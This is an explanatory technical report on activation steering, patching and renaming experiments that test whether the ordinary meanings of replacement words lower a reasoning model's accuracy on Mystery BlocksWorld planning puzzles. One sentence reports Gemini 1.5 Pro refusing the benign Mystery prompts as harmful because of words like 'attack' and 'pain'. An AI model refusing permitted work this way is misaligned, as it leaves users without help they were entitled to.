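# Early-layer activation steering as a test of whether word meanings affect a language model's answers

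## The question and the parts of the test

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while producing an answer, without changing its trained weights. Engineers mostly use it to control a model's output, for instance to make it less toxic or keep it on topic. Researchers can also use it in experiments, because if altering an internal quantity changes the model's answers, that quantity affected them.

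In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) steered a model while it worked on planning puzzles in which each of the puzzle's terms had been replaced with an unrelated word, so that "pick up" became "attack". Language models solve these puzzles less often than the original versions, although the rules are the same. One possible reason is that the ordinary meaning of "attack" interferes. One way to test this is to alter the numbers the model computes at the word "attack" in its first few layers.

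### One puzzle, two vocabularies

The puzzles come from BlocksWorld, an exercise in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, a hand can hold one block at a time, and the task is to build a required stack. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, chose it for testing language models because it is simple and has a long history in planning research.

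Five kinds of fact, which planning researchers call predicates, describe any arrangement: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, the hand is holding a block, a block is clear (nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it), and the hand is empty. Four actions change these facts. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true after it.

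Mystery BlocksWorld has the same rules as BlocksWorld but uses different words. The idea dates back to at least 1998, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott contributed a "mystery" domain with meaningless names to a planning competition. According to *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 and 2000 contests, the mystery problems were package-delivery problems with the names changed. In the best-known Mystery version of BlocksWorld, "on the table" becomes "planet", "clear" becomes "province", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on" becomes "craves". The actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". This report calls each new word a *replacement word* and a complete set of them a *naming*.

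| Action | Mystery name | Must hold first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | attack x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty |
| put down x | succumb x | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
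| unstack x from y | feast x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a four-block example short enough to solve by hand. The red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, and the goal is to have orange on red. Orange cannot move while yellow is on top of it, and stacking yellow on red would cover the block orange needs to go on, so the hand puts yellow on the table. Then it stacks orange on red.

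In the Mystery version, object a craves object b, object d craves object c, b and c are planet, a and d are province, and there is harmony. The goal is that c craves a. One can't picture this situation, but one can solve it by working backwards through the rules. Only "overcome" produces craving, and overcoming c from a requires province a, which already holds, and pain c, which does not. Attacking c would produce pain c, but it requires province c, which is missing. Feasting d from c produces province c but ends harmony, which "attack" also requires, so d must then succumb to restore harmony.

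| Step | BlocksWorld | Mystery BlocksWorld | Facts that permit the Mystery step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | feast d from c | d craves c, province d, harmony |
| 2 | put down yellow | succumb d | pain d |
| 3 | pick up orange | attack c | province c, planet c, harmony |
| 4 | stack orange on red | overcome c from a | pain c, province a |

For every puzzle, a sequence of actions solves the original if and only if the renamed sequence solves the renamed version. A naming pairs each old term with one new term. Checking whether an action is legal only requires comparing the terms in its preconditions with the terms that describe the current state, and a consistent renaming doesn't change the result of any comparison. Valmeekam and colleagues remark that the two versions are identical for a standard planning program.

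A plan-checking program marks each answer by testing whether every action is legal and whether the goal holds at the end. The answer need not be the shortest possible. The language model GPT-4 solved the ordinary version of this example in six steps, moving red to the table unnecessarily, and the answer counted as a success.

The prompts given to a language model match less closely than the rules do. The ordinary prompt explains BlocksWorld in conversational English ("I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time"), while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. The Mystery prompt's grammar is also odd in places. To put c onto a, one must "overcome c *from* a", although "from" suggests removing c. Comparing ordinary with Mystery puzzles therefore changes the style of the instructions as well as the words. Comparing one naming with another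 isolates the effect of the words better, and Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote fourteen namings besides the original.

### Two explanations

The model in their experiment, QwQ-32B, solves 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the Mystery ones under the original naming. Renaming makes two changes, and either could explain the drop. It removes words whose ordinary meanings help, since anyone who has read about picking things up already knows part of the rule, and it adds words with meanings of their own. The *word association* of "attack" is what the word suggests because of its use in ordinary text (violence, an opponent, harm), as opposed to its role in the puzzle, which is lifting a clear block off the table.

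According to the interference hypothesis, a word's ordinary meaning makes the model's plans worse. The activations that represent "attack" carry that meaning, later layers use it, and the plan goes wrong more often than it would if the word meant nothing. Consistent with this, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disguised games were harder for models when the disguise used real dictionary words than when it used random strings or placeholders such as "term1".

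The rival hypothesis is that Mystery puzzles are hard for reasons unrelated to what the replacement words mean. The helpful words are gone, the instructions are unfamiliar, and the solutions take longer to write out. QwQ-32B writes an average of 3,633 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an ordinary puzzle and 16,186 for a Mystery puzzle. Each run stops at 24,576 tokens, whether or not the model has reached an answer. Writing more than four times as much gives the model more chances to make a mistake and makes it more likely to reach the limit before answering.

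The two hypotheses predict different results from altering the model's internal representations of the replacement words. If the words' associations cause errors, weakening those associations should raise accuracy, especially for namings with the most misleading words. If the difficulty lies elsewhere, the same change only adds noise to a long calculation, and accuracy should stay level or fall. When Kharlapenko and colleagues added random vectors in early layers, accuracy rose, which they interpreted as a sign that the disturbance had broken up misleading associations. Both hypotheses could be partly true, and the question would then be how much of the drop in accuracy each one explains.

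### Inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens. A word such as "attack" may become two tokens, "att" and "ack". The model converts each token to a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. At each token position, every layer takes in the current vector, draws on the vectors at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and adds its result to the current vector. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and its value at one token and one layer is a *hidden state*, written h below. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

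Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that this design lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. So a change to the hidden state of "attack" at layer 5 can affect layer 6 and above at that word, and everything the model writes after it, but nothing earlier in the text.

QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, is a *reasoning model*. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to write a long *reasoning trace* before it answers. In a Mystery puzzle, the trace mentions "attack" many times, and each mention has its own hidden states, which depend on all the text before it. The model therefore has many internal representations of "attack" to examine or alter, rather than one, and they are spread over thousands of tokens and dozens of layers.

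### Steering and patching

A *steering vector* is usually a difference of averages. The experimenter collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and records the hidden states at one layer. The vector is then

v = (average h over texts with the property) − (average h over texts without it).

Whatever the two groups share cancels out, and v points from one group towards the other. To steer, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv at chosen tokens and then runs the remaining layers as usual. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. Kharlapenko and colleagues use a variant that blends h with v and then rescales the result to h's original length.

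In an early demonstration, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made a vector from two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting the second's hidden states from the first's (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023). Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector made from a single pair also contains any other differences between the two prompts. A successor method, *contrastive activation addition*, reduces that noise by averaging over hundreds of varied pairs (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2023).

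The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength, α. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts and sorted 1.4 million outputs into three outcomes: too weak to show the concept, successful, or too strong for a coherent reply. As α grew, the success rate rose and then fell. Over the whole range of strengths, it averaged between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and how the vector was made, and the useful range of α differed greatly between concepts. A steering experiment may therefore find no effect because it used the wrong α, or find harm only because the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model's replies in general.

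*Patching* replaces a hidden state outright, where steering adds to it. The replacement normally comes from the same model's run on a different text. In the example of Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes one prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a parallel prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". They copied the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, at the same layer, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The size of such an effect is

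ΔL = L(x | do(a = a′)) − L(x),

where L is some measure of the output for prompt x, and do(a = a′) means that the experimenter has set the internal state a to the imported value a′. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the patching effect in this way.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues at length that patching and steering support different conclusions, even though both can change an answer. A patched state is one that the model produced on some other text, so a successful patch shows that this state carries enough information to change the answer. Steering replaces the state h with h + αv, which may be a state that no text would produce. If this changes the answer, the model's output is sensitive to changes in the direction v, but further argument is needed to show that the model ordinarily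 uses that direction for anything.

### Why look in the early layers

If word associations interfere, they probably enter the computation in the early layers. The vector that goes into the first layer depends only on the token, and the layers then add context. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") from the hidden states of 25 models. For English, linear probes were right 80 to 100% of the time in the early layers and less often in later ones. Accuracy fell more gradually in the larger text-generating models. The largest model in the study had about 8 billion parameters, a quarter of QwQ-32B's size, so QwQ-32B may retain much of a word's identity even in its deep layers.

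Brain recordings fit the same general pattern. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded EEG from one person reading stories word by word and trained decoders to match it with the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Matching individual words worked best with the first two layers, while matching the surrounding passage improved with depth.

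The role that a puzzle assigns to a word appears in later layers. In QwQ-32B, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that hidden states for the same action under different names separate clearly from those for other actions only around layers 20 to 30. At layer 5, the hidden state at "attack" mostly represents the word's ordinary meaning and contains little about lifting blocks. Disturbing it there might damage the word's ordinary association before the model builds the puzzle role on top of it. A disturbance this early can still affect the output. When Turner and colleagues steered the older model GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings, the vector worked even at the first layer.

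"Early" is a loose term, though. The main experiment tested layers 1, 5 and 10 as its early layers, but meaning in the fuller sense may peak a little higher. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises work by Liu and colleagues showing that word meaning is easiest to read out around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers. If depth scales in proportion, that corresponds to layers 12 to 16 of QwQ-32B's 64.

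A more basic complication is that a replacement word both carries an association and serves as a label. The model can apply the rule for "attack" only if it can tell "attack" from "feast". The association and the label depend on the same early hidden states, so erasing those states would remove the interference but also leave the model unable to tell the puzzle's words apart. The test needs a disturbance strong enough to weaken the association without making the words indistinguishable, and nobody knows in advance whether such a setting exists.

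### What makes the test causal

A causal test changes one thing, holds everything else fixed and compares the outcomes. Steering comes close to this. The weights, puzzle and prompt stay the same, and the experimenter can remove the randomness in word choice by having the model always take the most probable next token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that, with this setting, only α can account for a difference between two outputs in its own steering experiment. The experiment also includes a run with α = 0, which catches any differences that come from the software. Because a single changed word early in a 16,000-token trace can change the rest, the outcome to compare is accuracy over many puzzles rather than the result on one.

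The test's weak point is that the vector may change more than one thing. The experimenter controls which vector is added, but the hypothesis is about word associations. A vector that weakens an association may also shorten the trace, make the label less distinct or move the model off an unproductive approach. The experimenter needs a separate measurement, a *manipulation check*, to show that the associations did weaken. Without one, a rise in accuracy shows that the vector helped, but not why.

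For that reason, steering alone is not enough evidence for or against interference. Renaming experiments vary the replacement words without changing the model's internals, and show whether some words do more harm than others. Recordings of hidden states show what the model represents at each layer, though a model can represent something that plays no part in its answer. Steering and patching test whether and how a representation affects the answer. Theoretical work sets out which causal claims an intervention can support in principle. Researchers have also tried steering in cases where they could check the results independently, which gives some idea of how often the method gives misleading results.

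## What changing the words alone shows

Anyone can test one prediction of the interference hypothesis without access to a model's internals. If the ordinary meaning of "attack" causes errors, a puzzle that uses "attack" for "pick up" should be harder than the same puzzle with a meaningless string of letters instead of "attack". Both versions remove the helpful words, but only the first adds a misleading one.

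### Misleading words against meaningless strings

Valmeekam and colleagues included both versions in PlanBench to test whether models plan from the rules in the prompt or rely on what they learned about blocks and hands from ordinary text. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems with the original words, 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. An older model, InstructGPT-3, solved 41, 14 and 6. Both models did slightly better with misleading words than with random strings, the reverse of the prediction. This is weak evidence against the prediction, though, because these scores are so close to zero. GPT-4 failed more than 95% of the problems without the original words, so misleading words could hardly lower its accuracy further.

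OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored high enough on the disguised problems for a difference to show. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the problems in the original words, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. Again, the misleading words lowered the score less than the random strings did. But the misleading version was in English and the random version was in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read. Earlier models had done worse with PDDL prompts, so the format may explain some of the gap. Small changes to a prompt can also affect the score considerably. Adding one worked example to the misleading version lowered o1-preview's score from 52.8% to 41.6%, a drop of 11.2 points, compared with the 15.5-point gap between the two disguises.

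One model in that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused to answer the Mystery prompts on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". So a word's associations can affect a model's output, although here they led to a refusal rather than a bad plan.

More recent results reverse the order. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a loop with a plan-checking program. The model proposes a plan, the program reports the first action that fails and the precondition it lacks, and the model revises. Direct prompting solved none of the renamed problems. With the loop, two of the three models did better on gibberish than on misleading words.

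| Model | Original words | Misleading words | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% (PDDL prompt) |
| Qwen3-32B, repair loop | 99.7% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, repair loop | 100% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, repair loop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The row for gpt-oss-120b shows the pattern that interference alone would produce. Its score did not drop when the helpful words were removed, but it dropped 23 points with misleading words. The difference for Qwen3-32B is too small to rely on, since a simpler repair loop with the same model solved 88% of the Mystery puzzles. Gemma 4 31B solved every puzzle. A general rule is hard to draw from these results. The loop also measures how well a model repairs a plan after an error message, which is a different skill from planning in one attempt. And a model may do well on random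 strings because it has seen that version of the puzzle before, as QwQ-32B's results below suggest.

### What losing the helpful words costs

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ran a cleaner experiment that changed only the names. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same forty BlocksWorld problems five times, always in PDDL, while replacing a growing share of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens.

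| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

Forty problems are too few to compare neighbouring rows, but the fall in successes from the top row to the bottom is fairly convincing. The model attempted a plan every time, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions as the names became less readable. Since the new names meant nothing, interference from their meanings can't explain the fall. Losing the helpful words was enough to remove about two-fifths of this model's successes.

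Kharlapenko and colleagues compared eight models on 300 four-block puzzles with the original Mystery naming, which also adds misleading words. GPT-4.1, instructed to reason step by step, fell from 92% to 18%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 40% to 2%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size and family as QwQ-32B but lacks the training for long reasoning, fell from 38% to zero. QwQ-32B had the highest Mystery score of the eight, at 35%.

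Long reasoning traces don't guarantee that kind of result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, solved 81% of the ordinary puzzles but 8% of the Mystery ones, even though its Mystery traces averaged 8,500 tokens.

Much stronger models lose far less when the words change. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, once in the original words and once with every name replaced by a random string. The tasks are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in the BlocksWorld set.

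| Model | Original words, all 360 tasks | Random strings, all 360 tasks | BlocksWorld only (45 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 → 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 → 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, and with random strings it nearly matched the 234 tasks solved by Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won its track at the 2023 planning competition. But its reasoning was substantially longer on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

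Its reasoning traces also show that it often worked out which puzzle it was solving, even with every name scrambled. It identified BlocksWorld and three other domains from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. This could have inflated its score, but by Corrêa and colleagues' counts, it lost a slightly larger share of tasks in the domains it identified (7 of 104) than in those it didn't (7 of 141).

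These results bound how much performance is lost when helpful words are removed, at least for the strongest model tested. They don't bound the interference from words' ordinary meanings, because random strings have none. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to invent vocabularies that would make another fail, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. The invented names cut planning success by over 70%, far more than random renaming did. But an automated search will exploit any weakness it finds, so the names may do their damage through odd spellings as well as through their meanings.

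### Twenty namings of one puzzle

The most detailed evidence on particular words comes from QwQ-32B. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested it on the fifteen namings in their main set and five they wrote later (numbers 16 to 20), keeping the rules and the type of prompt the same. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 65%.

| Naming | "Pick up", "put down", "stack", "unstack" become | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 0.65 |
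| 13 | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 0.48 |
| 2 | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 0.47 |
| 15 | summon, dismiss, fold, unravel | 0.34 |
| 1 | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 0.33 |
| 19 | transcend, sublimate, actualize, deconstruct | 0.33 |
| 20 | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| 17 | chop, serve, season, taste | 0.27 |
| 6 | decode, hibernate, thunder, quench | 0.26 |
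| 4 | swim, fire, deduct, respond | 0.25 |
| 9 | construct, demolish, reinforce, collapse | 0.25 |
| 5 | whisper, calculate, orbit, navigate | 0.24 |
| 14 | question, resolve, interweave, liberate | 0.24 |
| 7 | explore, ripen, weave, bloom | 0.19 |
| 12 | broadcast, receive, encrypt, decode | 0.16 |
| 11 | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 0.14 |
| 8 | harvest, ignite, carve, suspend | 0.11 |
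| 18 | release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
| 10 | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |
| 16 | open, close, connect, disconnect | 0.05 |

Some sets of words are much worse for this model than others, and the spread is too wide to be due to chance. With 100 puzzles per naming, the number used in the steering experiments, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.04. The standard deviation across the fourteen real-word namings in the main set is 0.12.

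Kharlapenko and colleagues explain the pattern by *semantic coherence*. Words like "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune" belong together and suggest rules of their own, such as planting before harvesting. A model that starts with those rules has to override them before it can use the puzzle's rules. "Attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" don't suggest a shared set of rules, so there is less to override. On this account, the harm comes from associations among the words, so unrelated names can be fairly harmless even if each has a strong meaning.

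The table gives some support for this. For seven namings, the paper's description points to one everyday domain or type of operation (gardening, law, open/close, communication, growth, construction and cooking). These average 0.16, and the other eleven real-word namings average 0.28. But this sorting involves judgement, and moving one or two namings to the other group would change the gap.

The five later namings are a better test because the researchers wrote them to check the idea. Open/close scored 0.05 and the abstract philosophical terms scored 0.33, both as expected. Cooking scored 0.27, slightly above the real-word average, which was unexpected because it is the most coherent naming of all. Its actions and its predicates ("plated", "fresh", "kitchen", "simmering" and "marinated") all come from one domain. The gardening naming uses gardening words only for its actions. Its predicates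 are "crystal", "puzzle", "vortex", "whispers" and "cipher", which are unrelated to gardening or to each other, yet it scored 0.05.

Another possibility is that words do the most harm when they contradict their roles. In naming 18, "release" means pick up, "grasp" means put down, "separate" means stack and "combine" means unstack. Every action word is close to the opposite of its meaning in the task, and accuracy was 0.07. The gardening naming has a similar reversal, since "plant" lifts a block off the table and "harvest" sets it down. Naming 13, which had the highest accuracy of the real-word namings, uses words that are fairly good hints. It calls a block "tethered" when it is on the table and "unburdened" when nothing is on top of it, and calls the hand "hollow" when it is empty. The open/close naming doesn't fit the pattern, though, because "connect" and "disconnect" are reasonable names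 for stacking and unstacking. Like coherence, contradiction is an explanation formed after seeing the scores, so it also needs a new test.

### What the meaningless namings add

Naming 20, which uses invented words, is the closest thing to a direct measure of interference in QwQ-32B. If ordinary meanings lower scores, the model should do much better with invented words than with real ones. It scored 0.29 with the invented words, against an average of 0.25 for the fourteen real-word namings in the main set, and it scored higher than 0.29 with five of the eighteen real-word namings. With 100 puzzles, the standard error on the 0.29 is about 0.045, so the true difference could easily be zero.

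Replacing the original words with invented ones lowered accuracy by 67 points, and replacing the invented words with typical real ones lowered it by about 4 more. Some of the 67 points may come from the change in prompt style between ordinary and Mystery puzzles. Even so, interference looks like a small part of the average loss. It could still be a large part for the worst namings, which scored 24 points below the invented words.

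A single invented naming is weak evidence, and it may understate the effect. Invented words usually break into more tokens than common ones, which lengthens a trace that is already close to the limit. They also aren't entirely meaningless, since "grample" resembles "grapple" and "trample", and "sprill" is one letter away from "spill". A dozen invented namings would give a much better estimate than one.

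The random strings of naming 3 scored 0.65, which would be the strongest evidence for interference in the table if QwQ-32B had not identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld in its traces. It translated the strings back into the familiar actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other namings. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the disguised puzzle was in the model's training data, and they left this naming out of their study of its internal representations.

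Naming 3 could be read as evidence for interference, but the results with invented words count against this. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified BlocksWorld from its structure, so a model may not need to have seen particular strings before. Meaningless names may leave the structure visible while misleading names hide it. Interference would then work by preventing recognition, and excluding naming 3 would discard relevant evidence. However, invented words hide the structure no more than random strings do, yet the researchers saw no sign of recognition with invented words, and accuracy was less than half as high. Earlier exposure to random-string puzzles explains this difference more easily.

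### Several routes to the same score

Renaming shows that wording matters, because accuracy differs by more than 40 points between one set of real words and another even though the rules stay the same. It does not show how the words affect accuracy. The namings differ in several ways at once, and the researchers did not match them for word length, number of tokens or frequency in ordinary text. The judgement of which words belong together is also informal. The researchers used the language model Claude both to generate the namings and to assess how their terms relate, and they give no coherence score to compare with accuracy.

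A low score with the labels "open", "close", "connect" and "disconnect" could have several causes. Their ordinary meanings might pull the model towards the wrong plan, as the interference hypothesis holds. But related words also resemble one another, and opposites such as "open" and "close" appear in much the same contexts. The model may therefore have trouble keeping the four labels apart over thousands of tokens, even if their ordinary meanings don't mislead it. Common verbs can also turn up in a reasoning trace in their everyday sense ("connect these two facts"), which can make it unclear which mentions refer to the puzzle. Or the labels may lead to longer traces that hit the length limit more often.

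Better namings could narrow this down. For example, one could keep the gardening words but reassign them, so that "harvest" means pick up and "plant" means put down. This would change only the fit between word and role, since the words, their frequency and their coherence would stay the same. If accuracy rose sharply, contradiction between word and role would be the more likely cause.

Even that result would not show how a contradictory word causes errors inside the model. The word could cause them in the first few layers, where the hidden state mostly reflects the word itself. It could equally cause them much later, for instance if the model builds the right role for "plant" but drifts back to the gardening sense while writing out a plan. Both cases predict the same accuracy under every naming, but the hidden states at "plant" would contain different information as the trace goes on.

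## How a word's internal representation changes with context

Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ-32B's hidden states while it worked on Mystery puzzles, to see whether its representation of "attack" shifts from the word's ordinary meaning towards its role in the puzzle, lifting a block. Each mention of the word has its own hidden states, so they needed a way to reduce the mentions around one point in the trace to a single vector.

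### One vector per action

At a chosen layer and token position, they look back over the last 100 tokens (the paper's appendix gives 200) and find every mention of an action's replacement word in a batch of traces. Then they average twice:

r(a) = average over all mentions of a of (average h over the mention's tokens).

For "attack", the mention's tokens are "att", "ack" and the token before them. Including the earlier token is slightly odd, because the model's state there can reflect a prediction of "attack" but not the word itself. When a replacement word is a single token, the token before it contributes half of the average.

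Much of r(a) has nothing to do with the particular action, such as the topic of the text and how far the trace has progressed. The four actions share this material, so subtracting their average removes it. The result is the *in-naming vector*:

r̃(a) = r(a) − (average of r over all actions).

This still combines the word's ordinary meaning with its role in the puzzle. The last step averages over namings, which gives the *cross-naming vector*:

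r̄(a) = average of r̃(a) over all namings.

The words differ from one naming to the next while the role stays the same, so averaging should leave only the role. The researchers average over predicates in the same way.

### When averaging removes the word

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions. The first measures how hostile a word sounds, and the second measures its role, with high values for picking up and low values for putting down.

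| Naming | Word | Role | Hidden state | Minus the naming's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | attack | pick up | (6, 3) | (2, 2) |
| A | succumb | put down | (2, −1) | (−2, −2) |
| B | illuminate | pick up | (1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| B | silence | put down | (5, −1) | (2, −2) |

The in-naming vector for "attack" is (2, 2), where the first number is hostility and the second is role. Averaging it with the vector for "illuminate" gives (0, 2), which cancels the hostility and leaves the role.

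Hostility cancelled because "attack" is the more hostile word in naming A and "illuminate" is the less hostile word in naming B. If naming B had used "seize" at (5, 3) and "soothe" at (1, −1), both in-naming vectors for picking up would be (2, 2). Their average, the cross-naming vector, would also be (2, 2), so it would contain hostility as well as the role, and nothing in the calculation would reveal this.

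Even without such a bias, averaging over a limited number of namings doesn't fully remove the word components. If these components are unrelated and equally long, the average of fourteen of them is 1/√14, or about 27%, as long as each one. That is tolerable in layers where the role component is large. In early layers, where hidden states contain little about the role, most of a cross-naming vector could be left over from the words.

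Averaging also keeps anything else the namings have in common. Stacking and unstacking always involve two objects, while picking up and putting down involve one. A model that had learned this grammatical difference but nothing about clear blocks or empty hands would still produce vectors that separate the first pair of actions from the second.

### What changes during the trace

The researchers took naming 1's vectors at 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens as references and measured their cosine similarity to the other namings' vectors throughout the trace. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors that point in unrelated directions. Vectors for the same action were always more similar than vectors for different actions. They also became more alike as the reasoning went on, then levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, which is typically when the model stops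 examining single actions and starts trying to build chains of them. The 2,000-token references did not show this increase.

A second comparison, with the cross-naming vectors from 7,000 tokens, also showed a rise and a plateau. Here the similarity between different actions became increasingly negative. Much of this drop follows from the calculation, though Kharlapenko and colleagues interpret it as the model actively telling the actions apart. The four centred vectors add up to zero, so if a vector becomes more similar to one of them, its average similarity to the other three has to fall. The positive similarities are also somewhat inflated, because each naming contributes to the average it is compared with. For fourteen unrelated vectors of equal length, this overlap alone would give a similarity of 0.27. The comparison between separate namings is better evidence because it avoids this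 inflation.

The third comparison used traces from ordinary BlocksWorld. Their vectors had almost no similarity to those from Mystery puzzles at first, but the similarity then rose substantially. This is evidence against a simple version of the interference explanation, because "pick up" has no misleading association to discard, yet its representation also moves towards the shared one. So at least part of the change comes from adding information about the puzzle, which could make two namings more alike while leaving each word's ordinary meaning intact.

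The change also depends on the layer. The researchers plotted the vectors from 7,000 tokens using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They found the separation by role around layers 20 to 30, and the clusters for the four roles had settled by layer 40.

### The same change in models that fail

This change in representation does not explain why QwQ-32B solves more Mystery puzzles than other models, because a weaker model shows it too. The researchers ran QwQ-32B's traces through its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained for long reasoning, and recorded the same vectors. The base model's representations changed in nearly the same way, only slightly more slowly, but it solved none of the Mystery puzzles when it attempted them itself.

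That comparison is not quite fair, because the base model was reading good reasoning rather than producing its own. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did write its own traces, and its representations also converged, with a plateau at about 7,000 tokens, but its Mystery score was less than a quarter of QwQ-32B's. Llama Nemotron Super 49B, which solved 19% of the Mystery puzzles, and two versions of Seed-OSS-36B showed the same pattern.

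Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that large language models in general adapt their representations, and that reasoning models differ in that they write enough text to use this adaptation. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit another, in which any model that reads thousands of tokens about "attack" will represent it differently and the ability to plan comes from something else.

### What the early layers do with a word

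Before the role of a word like "attack" appears, around layer 20, one of the model's early steps is to combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that a model normally reads as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". The second token is the same in both, so the model can distinguish the words only by bringing in information from the first.

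They used patching to find where this happens. In Llama 2-7B, they took one layer's attention output at "or" from a word the model had assembled successfully and copied it into the run of a word it hadn't. At layer 1 (counting from 0), this moved the result an average of 53% of the way towards the copied word. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then combines the attention output with the local token. Two-token words were mostly complete by layer 2, and six-token words by layer 6.

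Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models. Those that use rotary position encoding to represent word order, as QwQ-32B does, needed between one and five layers to assemble a word. A disturbance at layer 1 of QwQ-32B may therefore interrupt the assembly of "att" and "ack", while one at layer 10 probably acts on a finished word. Failed assembly can also change what the model predicts next. When the researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model's predictions included "raft", as if "d" had started a new word.

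All of the test words also exist as single tokens, so the timing may differ for invented words like "grample", which do not. The earlier paper *From Tokens to Words* (2024) places the process in early to middle layers and suggests that models match the pieces against an internal vocabulary larger than their list of tokens.

Models take longer to choose between a word's senses. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as "bank" and "mouse" in three models, including Qwen2.5-32B. They measured how far apart the two senses were in the hidden states. They also copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into another and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the first sentence. The figures below are for words with unrelated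 meanings, such as "bank", in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Layers | Median distance between senses | Predictions matching the copied sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 0.38 | 23–24% |
| 15–48 | 0.63 | 66–69% |
| 49–63 | 0.42 | 95% |

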